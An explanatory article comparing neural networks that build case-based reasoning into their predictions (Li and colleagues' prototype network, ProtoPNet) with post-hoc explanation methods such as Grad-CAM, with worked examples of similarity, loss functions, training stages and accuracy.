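# Case-based reasoning built into neural networks, compared with explaining a trained network afterwards

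## Case-based reasoning and two ways of explaining a neural network

Case-based reasoning (CBR) solves a new problem by finding similar past problems and reusing their solutions. Each stored example is called a case. A case might be a patient's symptoms with the diagnosis and treatment, or a description of a house with its sale price. Researchers in artificial intelligence have built case-based systems since the early 1980s. More recently, some have put the same procedure inside neural networks, programs that learn from labelled examples to do tasks such as identifying a bird or finding a tumour in an image. Such a network classifies an image by comparing it with stored examples, or with parts of them, and this comparison also serves as the explanation of the answer. The more common approach is to train an ordinary network and explain it afterwards with a separate method.

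### The case-based reasoning cycle

*Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) introduces a four-step cycle that later became the standard description of the method. The paper uses an example like that of a doctor whose patient reminds her of another she treated two weeks earlier for much the same symptoms. The doctor *retrieves* the earlier case and *reuses* its diagnosis and treatment, adapting them where the two patients differ. She then *revises* the proposal by testing it, either by applying it or by asking an expert, and repairing it if it fails. Finally, she *retains* whatever may help with later patients, so a case-based system learns each time it solves a problem. General knowledge can support every step. For example, knowing anatomy helps the doctor match patients by their symptoms and ignore their hair colour.

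Case-based reasoning assumes that similar problems have similar solutions. According to López de Mántaras, McSherry and colleagues, in *Retrieval, reuse, revision, and retention in case-based reasoning*, this holds on average in simple settings, and experience has supported it in many practical ones. The solutions a system finds therefore depend a good deal on how it measures similarity. The usual retrieval procedure, *k*-nearest neighbours, scores every stored case for its similarity to the new problem and returns the *k* highest-scoring cases.

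House prices make the arithmetic easy to follow, and *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) also uses them as its illustration. Suppose an estate agent wants to price a 100-square-metre house with three rooms, 4 km from the city centre, and has four past sales on file (the figures are invented).

| House | Floor area | Rooms | Distance to centre | Sale price | Similarity to the new house |
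|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 m² | 3 | 5 km | €310,000 | 0.945 |
| B | 140 m² | 5 | 4 km | €450,000 | 0.700 |
| C | 110 m² | 3 | 2 km | €350,000 | 0.890 |
| D | 60 m² | 2 | 12 km | €150,000 | 0.510 |

For each attribute, the agent divides the difference between the two houses by a fixed scale (here 100 m², 4 rooms and 10 km) and subtracts the result from 1 to get a similarity. She then takes a weighted average of the similarities, with weights of 0.5 for area, 0.2 for rooms and 0.3 for distance. House A differs from the new house by 5 m² and 1 km, so its score is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.945. With *k* = 2, the nearest neighbours are A and C, and the estimate is their average price, €330,000. If the house then sells for €322,000, the agent corrects her figure and files the sale as a fifth case.

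The method is appealing as a source of explanations because a seller who doubts the estimate can go and look at houses A and C. But which houses count as neighbours depends on the weights. If the agent gives distance a weight of 0.8 and the other two attributes 0.1 each, house B (0.91) overtakes house C (0.83), and the estimate rises to €380,000.

Aamodt and Plaza would hesitate to call this example typical, because they think a typical case has a richer structure than a labeled list of values and a typical case-based system can adapt an old solution to new circumstances. The neural networks called "case-based" are among the simpler case-based systems. They retrieve cases and reuse them only in the limited sense of adding up evidence from them. After training, they do not revise their answers or retain new cases.

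### What a neural network classifier computes

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear functions. The chain contains many adjustable numbers called weights, which training changes step by step until the network's outputs agree with the labels of the training examples. In an image classifier, most of the chain belongs to the backbone, which turns the pixels into features, numbers that are more useful than the pixels for telling the classes apart.

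The bird classifiers in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) take an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers in all. The backbone converts the image into a grid of 7 by 7 positions. Each position corresponds roughly to one region of the image and holds a feature vector, an ordered list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers depending on the version. Simpler images need fewer numbers. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) compressed handwritten digits of 784 pixels into vectors of 40 numbers. Each vector is a point in the latent space, which has as many dimensions as the vector has numbers. The distance between two points is used to measure how different two inputs are.

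An ordinary classifier condenses the grid into a single feature vector $z$ and computes a score for each class $k$ as a weighted sum of the features:

$$s_k = \sum_j w_{kj} z_j$$

These scores are called logits. Finally, the softmax turns them into probabilities by dividing each $\exp(s_k)$ by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three bird species become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weighted sum shows how much each feature contributed to the result, but it is much harder to tell what the features stand for or how the backbone computed them. This is why people call such a network a black box.

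Pixel distances can be a poor measure of how similar two images look, which is a reason to compare feature vectors instead. Suppose a row of six pixels alternates between black and white, 0 1 0 1 0 1. Shifting the stripes by one pixel gives 1 0 1 0 1 0. A person sees the same stripes, but every pixel has changed, and the sum of the squared differences is 6, the largest value possible. A row of plain grey, with 0.5 everywhere, is only 1.5 away from the original. Li and colleagues note that nearest-neighbour classifiers tend to perform poorly on raw pixels, and they count the learned latent space among the main advantages of their design. Zhang and Isola (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, compared people's judgements of how similar images look with several automatic measures. Distances between network features agreed with the human judgements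 far better than pixel differences and other traditional measures did. This held for networks of different designs, including some that had learned without labels.

Better agreement on average does not guarantee agreement in a given case. Brendel and Bethge (2019) point out in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* that two images with similar latent vectors need not share any feature that a person would recognise. The same uncertainty applies to explanations based on comparisons in a network's latent space.

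### Post-hoc and built-in explanations

A post-hoc method explains a network after training, without changing it. A built-in explanation consists of steps the network itself takes to reach its prediction. Nauta and Seifert (2023) express the difference in symbols in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*. A model is a function $f$ that maps an input $x$ to a prediction $f(x)$. A post-hoc method adds a second function, $e$, to describe $f$, whereas in a built-in design $e$ and $f$ are the same function.

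Li and colleagues built case-based reasoning into the network because they distrusted explanations produced by a separate function. They argue that it may be easy to construct several convincing but contradictory explanations of one prediction, none of which gives the actual reason. In *This looks like what?*, a survey of networks that compare image parts with learned examples, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) likewise hold that post-hoc methods only approximate the model, but they say that built-in designs have not yet become a competitive alternative.

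Equating $e$ with $f$ also has limits, which Nauta and Seifert describe. A built-in explanation of this type shows which stored examples the network matched and how it combined the matches, but not the calculations in the backbone. The network also compares vectors rather than the pictures the user sees. A step added to the model turns each vector back into a picture for display, and nothing in the design guarantees that this step is accurate.

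### Heatmaps and examples

Explanations of image classifiers also differ in what they show. A heatmap marks the image regions said to matter for the prediction with a coloured overlay. An explanation by example presents other images, or parts of them, that resemble the input. Chen and colleagues stress that a heatmap can mark a bird's head without showing what the head resembles. When a network misread a handwritten 6 as a 1, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, explained the error with a nearby training image from the class "1".

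Either format can be post-hoc or built-in, which makes four combinations:

| | Heatmap | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | Grad-CAM: computes a map from a finished network | Twin-systems: retrieve training cases to explain a finished network |
| Built-in | BagNet: adds up class scores from small image patches | ProtoPNet: compares parts of an image with parts of training images |

Grad-CAM comes from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. The user picks a class, say "dog". The last convolutional layer of the backbone holds a stack of feature maps $A^k$, grids that record how strongly each feature is present at each position. The method calculates how much the logit for "dog" would change if each value in a map changed slightly, and averages these rates over the map to obtain a weight $\alpha_k$. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative results to zero:

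$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

For VGG-16, a widely used network, Grad-CAM produces a coarse grid of 14 by 14 values, which software stretches over the image as colours. Its weights are a linear approximation of everything between the feature maps and the logit, so the map can misrepresent what the network computes there. But Grad-CAM leaves the network unchanged, so VGG-16's top-ranked class was wrong for 30.38 per cent of the test images with or without it. Class activation mapping, an older heatmap method, required changing the last layers and retraining the network, and the altered network was wrong for 33.40 per cent.

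BagNet, designed by Brendel and Bethge, makes its heatmap from the same scores it uses for its prediction. The network cuts the image into small overlapping patches, at most 33 by 33 pixels, and computes 2,048 features for each. It uses these features to give the patch a score for every class, and the average of the patch scores for a class is that class's logit. The heatmap shows each patch's score at its position in the image, so it is an exact account of how the patches contributed to the logit, not an approximation. Using these maps, Brendel and Bethge found that the network often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. How the network gets from the pixels of one patch to a score is as hard to understand as in any other network. BagNet is also slower than ResNet-50, the standard network it is based on (155 images a second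 against 570). Its best version placed the correct class among its top five for 87.6 per cent of the images in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and its designers say that it gives up a little accuracy for interpretability.

The twin-system and ProtoPNet both draw on past cases. The twin-system pairs a neural network with a separate case-retrieval system, which uses the same training data to find cases that explain the network's predictions. ProtoPNet compares the input with prototypes as part of making its prediction. These prototypes are vectors that it learns during training. An earlier network by Li and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with whole images.

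### Faithfulness

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) therefore separate plausibility, how convincing people find an explanation, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They imagine a language-processing system that highlights words as the reasons for its answer, but picks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

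Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that it be measured in degrees because an explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, and so must fail for some input. They apply the same standard to built-in explanations. Cynthia Rudin argues for models that are interpretable by design, but Jacovi and Goldberg reply that researchers must test whether a model is interpretable, as they would any other claim.

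"What the model computes" can mean the output or the steps that lead to it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term behavioural faithfulness for explanations that give the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness for those that also match its internal steps. In the earlier example, the rule "€3,300 per square metre" gives exactly the agent's estimate of €330,000 for the house, but it misdescribes the method, since the agent averaged two past sales.

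Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define. One common test, sufficiency, keeps only the words an explanation picks out and checks whether the model's score stays about the same. Another, comprehensiveness, deletes those words and checks whether the score falls. For example, a classifier might rate a film review as negative whenever it contains "awful" or "dreadful". If a review contains both words, an explanation that picks out only "awful" passes the sufficiency test but fails the comprehensiveness test, because "dreadful" alone keeps the score the same. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two tests, and a third that compares predicted with actual changes in the score, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the general definition of faithfulness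 leaves choices that have to be made according to the explanation's purpose. Their proof applies to explanations that mark or score parts of the input, such as heatmaps.

Building case-based reasoning into a neural network may reduce its accuracy, and it requires training a new network. A post-hoc method avoids both problems because it explains a network that is already trained, but its explanation may misdescribe that network. The question is what designers gain and lose by building cases in instead of explaining the network they already have.

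## Li and colleagues' network: whole images compared with learned prototypes

Li and colleagues posted an early network with built-in cases in 2017 and presented it at the AAAI conference in 2018. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey by Rudin, Chen and colleagues, credits it as the first to combine deep learning with classification by prototypes. The survey and the network paper have two authors in common. The network learns a small set of prototypes, each standing for a whole image, and classifies a new image by its distances from them.

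Rudin and colleagues give two reasons for using prototypes instead of nearest neighbours. A nearest-neighbour classifier may have to compare each new image with every training image, which in the handwritten-digit experiment would mean 55,000 comparisons instead of 15. The nearest neighbour may also be a poor representative of its class. Li and colleagues define a prototype as a vector "very close or identical" to an encoded training example, and their training procedure encourages this closeness without requiring an exact match.

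### From image to probability

The encoder $f$ is the network's backbone. For digits it has four layers, which turn the 28 by 28 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid, then 7 by 7, then 4 by 4, and finally 2 by 2 with ten numbers at each position. Those 40 numbers are the image's code, $z = f(x)$. The last layer keeps every number between 0 and 1, so Li and colleagues can start the prototypes at random points in the same range before adjusting them in training.

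The prototype layer then calculates the squared distance between the code and each prototype $p_j$:

$$d_j = \lVert z - p_j \rVert^2$$

To measure how far an image's code is from a prototype, the network subtracts one list of numbers from the other, squares the differences and adds them up. If each list had only two numbers, the squared distance between a code of (0.2, 0.9) and a prototype at (0.5, 0.5) would be 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25.

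The network then computes logits and applies the softmax as an ordinary classifier does, but with distances in place of features:

$$s_k = \sum_j w_{kj} d_j$$

In the simplest version, each class has one prototype, with a weight of −1 for its own class and 0 for the others. The network then always predicts the class with the nearest prototype. But designers rarely know in advance how many prototypes a class needs, so Li and colleagues usually let training set the weights. Every prototype then affects the score of every class, and the design doesn't assign prototypes to particular classes.

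The decoder, $g$, turns a code back into an image. A prototype has the same form as a code, so the decoder can turn it into an image too. Deleting the decoder after training would not change the network's predictions.

### The cost function

Training adjusts the encoder, decoder, prototypes and weights together to lower a single cost:

$$L = E + \lambda R + \lambda_1 R_1 + \lambda_2 R_2$$

$E$ is the classification error, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives an error of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives an error of 2.3. $R$ is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between an image's pixels and those the decoder produces from the image's code. Both are averages over the training images. The factors $\lambda$, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the other terms relative to $E$, and Li and colleagues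 set all three to 0.05 for digits.

The last two terms concern the $m$ prototypes and the $n$ training images:

$$R_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_i \lVert p_j - f(x_i)\rVert^2 \qquad R_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_j \lVert f(x_i) - p_j\rVert^2$$

$R_1$ is the average squared distance from each prototype to the nearest encoded training image. $R_2$ is the average squared distance from each encoded training image to the nearest prototype. Suppose a code had one number instead of 40, and four training images had the codes 1, 2, 8 and 9. Prototypes at 1 and 2 would give an $R_1$ of 0, because each coincides with a training image, but an $R_2$ of 21.25, because both are far from 8 and 9. Prototypes at 1, 5 and 9 would give a low $R_2$ of 0.5 but an $R_1$ of 3, because the prototype at 5 is far from every training image.

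$R_1$ is meant to make the prototypes decode to realistic images. The decoder is a continuous function, so nearby codes should decode to similar pictures, and a prototype close to a real image's code should look like that image. Continuity alone does not determine how close the codes must be. Li and colleagues apply $R_1$ only to the batch of images at each training step (250 for digits), since searching the whole training set every time would take too long. $R_2$ spreads the prototypes over the data. Li and colleagues add that it keeps the explanations faithful, because it makes the network classify each image using prototypes near it.

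Li and colleagues tested both terms on computer-generated colour pictures of cars, 64 by 64 pixels. The network had 11 prototypes and had to identify the viewing angle from 11 possibilities between −75° and 75°. When they removed $R_1$, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images, with or without $R_2$. When they removed only $R_2$, some prototypes resembled each other and the set no longer covered the full range of inputs. They judged these results by eye from a series of pictures, and give no accuracies for the versions with terms removed.

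With the full cost function, all the decoded cars had the same average colour. Li and colleagues infer that the network had learned to ignore colour, which doesn't help in judging a car's angle. The prototypes for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothes, kept the outline of a garment but lost its stripes or collar. Leaving out irrelevant detail may make a prototype clearer, but it also makes the prototype less like an actual case. The house seller in the earlier example could visit the houses behind the estimate, but there may be no car in the training set with the average colour.

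### How the network classifies a handwritten 6

For digits, Li and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of grey images of handwritten digits. After training, the decoder drew three of the 15 prototypes as 6s, three as 2s, two as 3s and one as each of the other digits. In two of the 6s the loop ends at the bottom, and in the third it ends more to the side.

Each prototype has ten weights, one for each digit. The prototype that looks like a 0 has a weight of −25.66 for the class "0" and weights between −1.77 and 6.16 for the other classes. The large negative weight indicates the prototype's own class because the network multiplies each weight by the image's distance from the prototype. The farther an image is from the 0 prototype, the more this lowers its score for "0", with almost no reduction when the distance is near zero.

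Li and colleagues print the weights and all the distances for one test image of a 6, so a reader can recalculate the logits. The table shows this calculation for "6" and for "0", the class with the second-highest score.

| Prototype | Distance from the image | Weight for "6" | Effect on "6" | Weight for "0" | Effect on "0" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 6 | 0.29 | −11.12 | −3.22 | −5.52 | −1.60 |
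| Another 6 | 0.41 | −10.56 | −4.33 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| The closest 6 | 0.15 | −11.20 | −1.68 | −0.18 | −0.03 |
| The 0 | 0.70 | 1.82 | 1.27 | −25.66 | −17.96 |
| The other eleven together | 0.88 to 1.69 | | 32.29 | | 29.54 |
| Logit | | | 24.33 | | 10.18 |

The logit for "6" is 14 higher than the logit for "0", which makes "6" more than a million times as probable. Li and colleagues give the probability of "6" as 99.99 per cent.

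The three prototypes that look like a 6 lower the score for "6" by 9.23, though they would lower it much more if the image were further from them. The score is high because the image is far from the other twelve prototypes, all of which have positive weights for "6". The class "0" loses mainly because of the 0 prototype, without which it would have scored about 28 and won. Li and colleagues give much the same account, in which each wrong class loses points through some prototype that the image does not resemble, leaving the correct class with the highest score. The calculation therefore works largely by elimination, and "This is a 6 because it looks like these 6s" is only a loose summary of it.

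One prototype is an exception to the usual pattern. Li and colleagues label it a 2, but its most negative weights are for "7" (−4.82) and "8" (−4.14), while its weight for "2" is −2.69. They suggest that the three classes share it. Hiding the tail of this 2 makes it look like a 7, and joining its upper-left end to its lower-right end makes it look like an 8. This explanation is plausible, but a user who saw only the picture would take the prototype as evidence about 2s.

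García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025), in *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, found a more striking mismatch between what a prototype looks like and the class its weights favour. They extended the design to several prototype layers and trained it to tell 0s from all other digits. They then copied the four prototypes of the deepest layer into a network with a single prototype layer, and kept them fixed while they trained the rest. The new network was 99.83 per cent accurate. One of its prototypes decoded to a clear 0, and the twelve test images nearest to it were all 0s, yet its weights tied it more strongly to the class "other" (66 per cent after normalisation). The network still classified those twelve images correctly. It could do so because a prototype very close to an image adds almost nothing to the class scores, whatever its weights, so the other prototypes determine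 the class.

In a ten-digit version, García-Cuesta and colleagues fixed the prototypes at random values. To their surprise, the accuracy was about the same, and the prototypes still decoded to sharp digits. Training had apparently fitted the encoder and decoder to the prototypes, although one would expect the prototypes to move towards the data. A sharp picture is therefore weak evidence that a prototype has captured anything about a class. Li and colleagues do train their prototypes, so these results may overstate the problem in the original network, but the shared 2 shows that it can occur there too.

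### Accuracy

To measure how much accuracy their network lost by using prototypes, Li and colleagues trained similar networks without them. For Fashion-MNIST, they instead compared their network with published results for ordinary networks of similar complexity.

| Dataset | Test images | Prototype network | Ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 99.22% | 99.24% without the prototype layer; 99.23% without the decoder as well |
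| Cars | 154 | 93.5% | 94.2% without either |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10,000 | 89.95% | 87.6% to 92.5% (published results) |

Li and colleagues conclude from the MNIST results that the prototype design does not reduce accuracy, "at least not in this case". They reason that a task may have many almost equally accurate models, and that the extra loss terms steer training towards one that people can interpret.

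The caution is justified. The differences on MNIST amount to one or two images in 10,000, and ordinary networks already classify over 99 per cent of the digits correctly, so the prototype layer was unlikely to reduce accuracy much. On the cars, the difference is one of 154 test images. Each accuracy there has a margin of error of about four percentage points in either direction, and the images show only 14 different cars, so the test could easily have missed a real loss of two or three points. The published range for Fashion-MNIST is almost five points wide. None of the three datasets has more than 11 classes, and all the images are small and show single objects.

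Li and colleagues also noticed that $R_1$ and $R_2$ seemed to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits its training images at the expense of new ones. On the cars, the network with prototypes was 4.7 points less accurate on test images than on training images, compared with 5.6 points for the network without them. That difference is also too small to mean much.

A later design offers better evidence that whole-image prototypes need not reduce accuracy, even on small photographs. *ProtoVAE* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2022) kept the decoder and the whole-image prototypes but used a variational autoencoder, which encodes an image as a small region of the latent space instead of a single point. It also added a loss term that keeps the prototypes of one class from collapsing into each other. Over four runs, the network averaged 84.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs,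 against 83.9 per cent for an ordinary network with the same encoder. On Fashion-MNIST the figures were 91.9 and 91.5 per cent. However, the encoder in this comparison was small, and larger networks do far better on CIFAR-10.

### Why they avoided post-hoc explanations

Besides the risk of contradictory explanations, Li and colleagues see a problem with activation maximisation, a post-hoc method that searches for the input producing the strongest response in some part of a trained network. The images it finds tend to be grey and meaningless to people, so researchers add a preference for more natural ones. The result then mixes the network's computation with the researchers' preference, and Li and colleagues question why anyone should trust it. They also discuss deconvolution, which projects a network's internal activity back onto pixels. It can show which parts of an image activate a feature,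 but not how the network gets from its features to a decision.

The first objection also applies to Li and colleagues' own pictures. The network calculates its prediction from the distances and weights, whereas the decoder learns from a separate loss term to draw things that look like training images. A decoded prototype therefore reflects both what the network has stored and what the decoder has learned to draw. Li and colleagues answer that the decoder is accurate. On MNIST, its average reconstruction error was 4.22 per image, or typically about 0.07 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. But that error was measured on training images, and a prototype may not match any of them.

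Li and colleagues write that their network lets people "partially trace the path of classification for a new observation". For a digit, one can follow the calculation from the 40-number code through 15 distances and 150 weights to ten probabilities. The encoder, which produces this code, remains a black box. If it put a badly written 4 close to the prototype of a 9, the explanation would show the small distance but not the reason for it.

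### Whole images and the decoder problem

Comparing whole images works for digits because one 6 usually resembles another as a whole. Rudin and colleagues point out that many things resemble different past examples in different respects. A strawberry cheesecake recipe may share its sauce with a strawberry pancake recipe and the rest with a plain cheesecake recipe. A network that compares only whole recipes cannot match these parts to different recipes.

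The decoder caused a more immediate problem. Chen and colleagues, who include three of the four original authors, report that it fails to produce realistic prototypes when the training images are natural photographs. A likely reason is that a short code cannot store every feather and twig in a photograph of a bird. A decoder trained to minimise squared pixel errors does best by averaging over the possible versions of the missing details, which blurs the image.

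*AutoProtoNet* (2022) describes a similar problem with a decoder added to a network that learns new classes from a few examples each. On one set of small photographs, the decoded prototypes were generally too blurry for a person to tell whether the network had learned a class properly. The paper attributes the blur partly to the photographs' low resolution.

Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues (2024), in *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That*, later removed the approximation by making the encoder exactly reversible, so running it backwards turns any code into its one corresponding image. Each of their prototypes is a probability distribution instead of a point, so they can draw several images from it and see what varies. They report accuracy comparable to that of other prototype networks.

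In 2019, Chen and colleagues simplified the design by dropping the decoder. In their network, ProtoPNet, each prototype is the encoding of part of a training photograph, and the explanation shows that part of the photograph.

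## ProtoPNet: parts of an image compared with parts of training images

Chen and colleagues presented ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network, at NeurIPS 2019 and tested it mainly on CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. Closely related birds may differ in only a few places, such as the head or the bars on a wing, and a comparison of whole photographs could depend more on the bird's pose and the background than on these details. Training requires the species name for each photograph, but nobody has to mark where the head or the wing is.

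### From a photograph to a prediction

The backbone starts with the convolutional layers of a standard network already trained on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues tried six such networks, two each from the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families. They added two small layers that set the length of the feature vectors, and the second also keeps every number in the vectors between 0 and 1. The backbone turns each photograph into the 7 by 7 grid described earlier. The feature vector at each position is a latent patch, so a photograph has 49 latent patches.

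A prototype is a vector of the same length as a latent patch. Each of the 200 species has ten prototypes, for a total of 2,000. In ProtoPNet, each prototype is assigned to a single species before training begins, whereas Li and colleagues usually let training determine the assignment.

The network measures the squared distance between a prototype $p_j$ and each latent patch $z$ of the photograph, converts these distances to similarities, and keeps the highest:

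$$g_j = \max_{z}\, \log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\varepsilon}$$

The logarithm is natural, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number that keeps the similarity finite when the distance is zero. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, an exact match has a similarity of about 9.2. A squared distance of 0.01 gives log(1.01/0.0101) = log 100, or about 4.6. A squared distance of 1 gives log(2/1.0001), or about 0.69, and a squared distance of 10 gives only about 0.1.

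One close match can therefore outweigh half a dozen poor ones. Li and colleagues' digit network worked largely by elimination, whereas ProtoPNet adds to a species' score for what the photograph resembles, which is closer to what people mean by "this looks like that".

Taking the highest of the 49 similarities is called max pooling. It discards the position of the match, so a head prototype scores the same whether the matching patch is at the top of the photograph or in a bottom corner. Two good matches also count no more than one. The network does not check whether the matched parts are arranged as they would be on a bird.

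The last layer computes the logits and probabilities as in the digit network, but from similarities instead of distances:

$$s_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\, g_j$$

For one photograph, this involves 98,000 distances, 2,000 similarities and 400,000 weights. The arithmetic is as simple as before, but nobody could follow all of it by hand, so an explanation for a user can include only part of it.

### How the network classifies a woodpecker

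Chen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. They show three of the prototypes that support the correct species and three that support the red-cockaded woodpecker. Multiplying each similarity by its weight gives a number of points, and the points for each species add up to its logit.

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied: head | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
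| Red-bellied: wing | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Red-bellied: a third part | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| Everything else | | | 15.807 |
| **Total for red-bellied** | | | **32.736** |
| Red-cockaded: first part | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| Red-cockaded: second part | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| Red-cockaded: third part | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |
| Everything else | | | 9.924 |
| **Total for red-cockaded** | | | **16.886** |

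The weights are all close to 1, so the difference comes almost entirely from the similarities. If $\varepsilon$ is again 0.0001, the head's similarity of 6.499 corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.0014. The best red-cockaded match has a squared distance of about 0.094, nearly 70 times as large.

The illustration shows only the best three matches, which supply 52 per cent of the points for the red-bellied woodpecker and 41 per cent of those for the red-cockaded. The rest of the points come from comparisons that the illustration leaves out, although they are available because the network computes them all.

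The totals are also easy to misread. The red-cockaded woodpecker has about half as many points as the red-bellied, but the softmax depends on the difference between logits, here 15.85, which makes the red-bellied woodpecker more than seven million times as probable. A species can also get a few points without resembling the photograph, because similarity is never quite zero and the small values from its ten prototypes add up. In another example by Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow has a logit of 27.895 for its own species and between 4.7 and 5.7 for an albatross, a bunting, a cardinal and a yellowthroat.

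### First training stage: shaping the latent space

Chen and colleagues divide training into three stages, which they can repeat. In the first, they adjust the backbone and the prototypes together but hold the weights of the last layer fixed. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. If a photograph of a sparrow contains a patch close to a woodpecker prototype, the sparrow's logit falls. Because the weights are fixed, training can correct this only by changing the latent space or moving the prototype.

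The cost to minimise has three terms:

$$L = \mathrm{CrsEnt} + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{Clst} + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{Sep}$$

The cross-entropy, CrsEnt, is the same classification error that Li and colleagues used. The other two are the cluster cost and the separation cost. For $n$ training photographs, where $x_i$ is a photograph, $y_i$ its species and $P_{y_i}$ the set of ten prototypes for that species, they are:

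$$\mathrm{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p_j \in P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z \in f(x_i)} \lVert z-p_j\rVert^2$$

$$\mathrm{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p_j \notin P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z \in f(x_i)} \lVert z-p_j\rVert^2$$

The cluster cost is low when every photograph has a latent patch close to a prototype of its own species. The separation cost has a minus sign, so it is low when every patch is far from all prototypes of other species. Chen and colleagues present the separation cost as new, and Li and colleagues had no equivalent.

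For example, suppose each latent patch is a single number, and a photograph of a sparrow has patches at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. There are two sparrow prototypes, at 0.3 and 0.6, and one woodpecker prototype, at 0.7. The closest sparrow pair is the patch at 0.4 and the prototype at 0.3, so the photograph adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the cluster cost before averaging. The woodpecker prototype is closest to the patch at 0.9, so the photograph adds −(0.2²) = −0.04 to the separation cost. Moving that prototype to 0.65 would put it 0.25 from the patches at 0.4 and 0.9 and lower the contribution to −0.0625.

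The sparrow prototype at 0.6 does not affect either cost for this photograph. The cluster cost requires only one good match per photograph, and neither cost requires a species' ten prototypes to differ, so two of them can end up representing the same part. To prevent this, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) later added a rule to their own version, in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, by which a prototype that would duplicate another takes the next most similar patch instead.

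The separation cost favours prototypes of parts that only one species has. A prototype of open sea would be close to patches from photographs of gulls, albatrosses and terns, so the cost would push it away from them. Some background prototypes still remain. Chen and colleagues detect them by looking up the training patches nearest to each prototype. When those patches come from several species, the prototype usually represents background, and a separate pruning step can remove it.

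CUB-200-2011 has 5,994 training photographs, only about 30 per species, so the designers trained on 30 altered copies of each photograph, or about 180,000 images in total.

### Second stage: projection onto training patches

At the end of the first stage, a prototype is a point in the latent space that may not coincide with any part of any photograph. Projection replaces it with the nearest latent patch from a training photograph of the same species:

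$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in Z_j} \lVert z-p_j\rVert$$

$Z_j$ is the set of all latent patches from the training photographs of that species. About 30 photographs of 49 patches each give roughly 1,470 candidates. According to the instructions Chen, Li and colleagues published with their code, *ProtoPNet*, the search for prototypes covers only the original photographs, not the altered copies.

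Projection makes each prototype match a real example exactly, whereas Li and colleagues' loss term $R_1$ only kept prototypes near real examples. A user can then look up each prototype as a case in the ordinary sense of the word. The search also takes little computation. One reviewer of Chen and colleagues' paper worried about how much computation it would take to go over all possible patches, but Chen and colleagues note in the published version that projection has the same time complexity as an ordinary convolutional layer followed by averaging.

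A prototype matches its photograph only as long as the backbone stays the same. If the designers return to the first stage of training, the backbone changes and encodes the same bird's head slightly differently, so they have to project the prototypes again. The last step of training must therefore not change the backbone or the prototypes.

### Third stage: refitting the last layer

In the third stage only the weights of the last layer change. Training minimises the classification error plus a penalty on the weights between prototypes and species they do not belong to:

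$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{CrsEnt}_i + \lambda \sum_{k}\ \sum_{j:\,p_j \notin P_k} \lvert w_{kj}\rvert$$

These 398,000 weights start at −0.5. A penalty on their absolute values tends to push them towards zero unless they clearly reduce the error. The penalty does not apply to the 2,000 weights between prototypes and their own species, which is why the woodpecker's weights could rise from 1 to values such as 1.180. The optimization problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in an inferior local solution.

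Chen and colleagues want the penalised weights near zero because negative weights let the network reason by exclusion. With a weight of −0.5, a photograph can score highly as a cardinal partly because it does not look like a sparrow. Without the negative weights, an explanation that cites only the predicted species' prototypes is more accurate.

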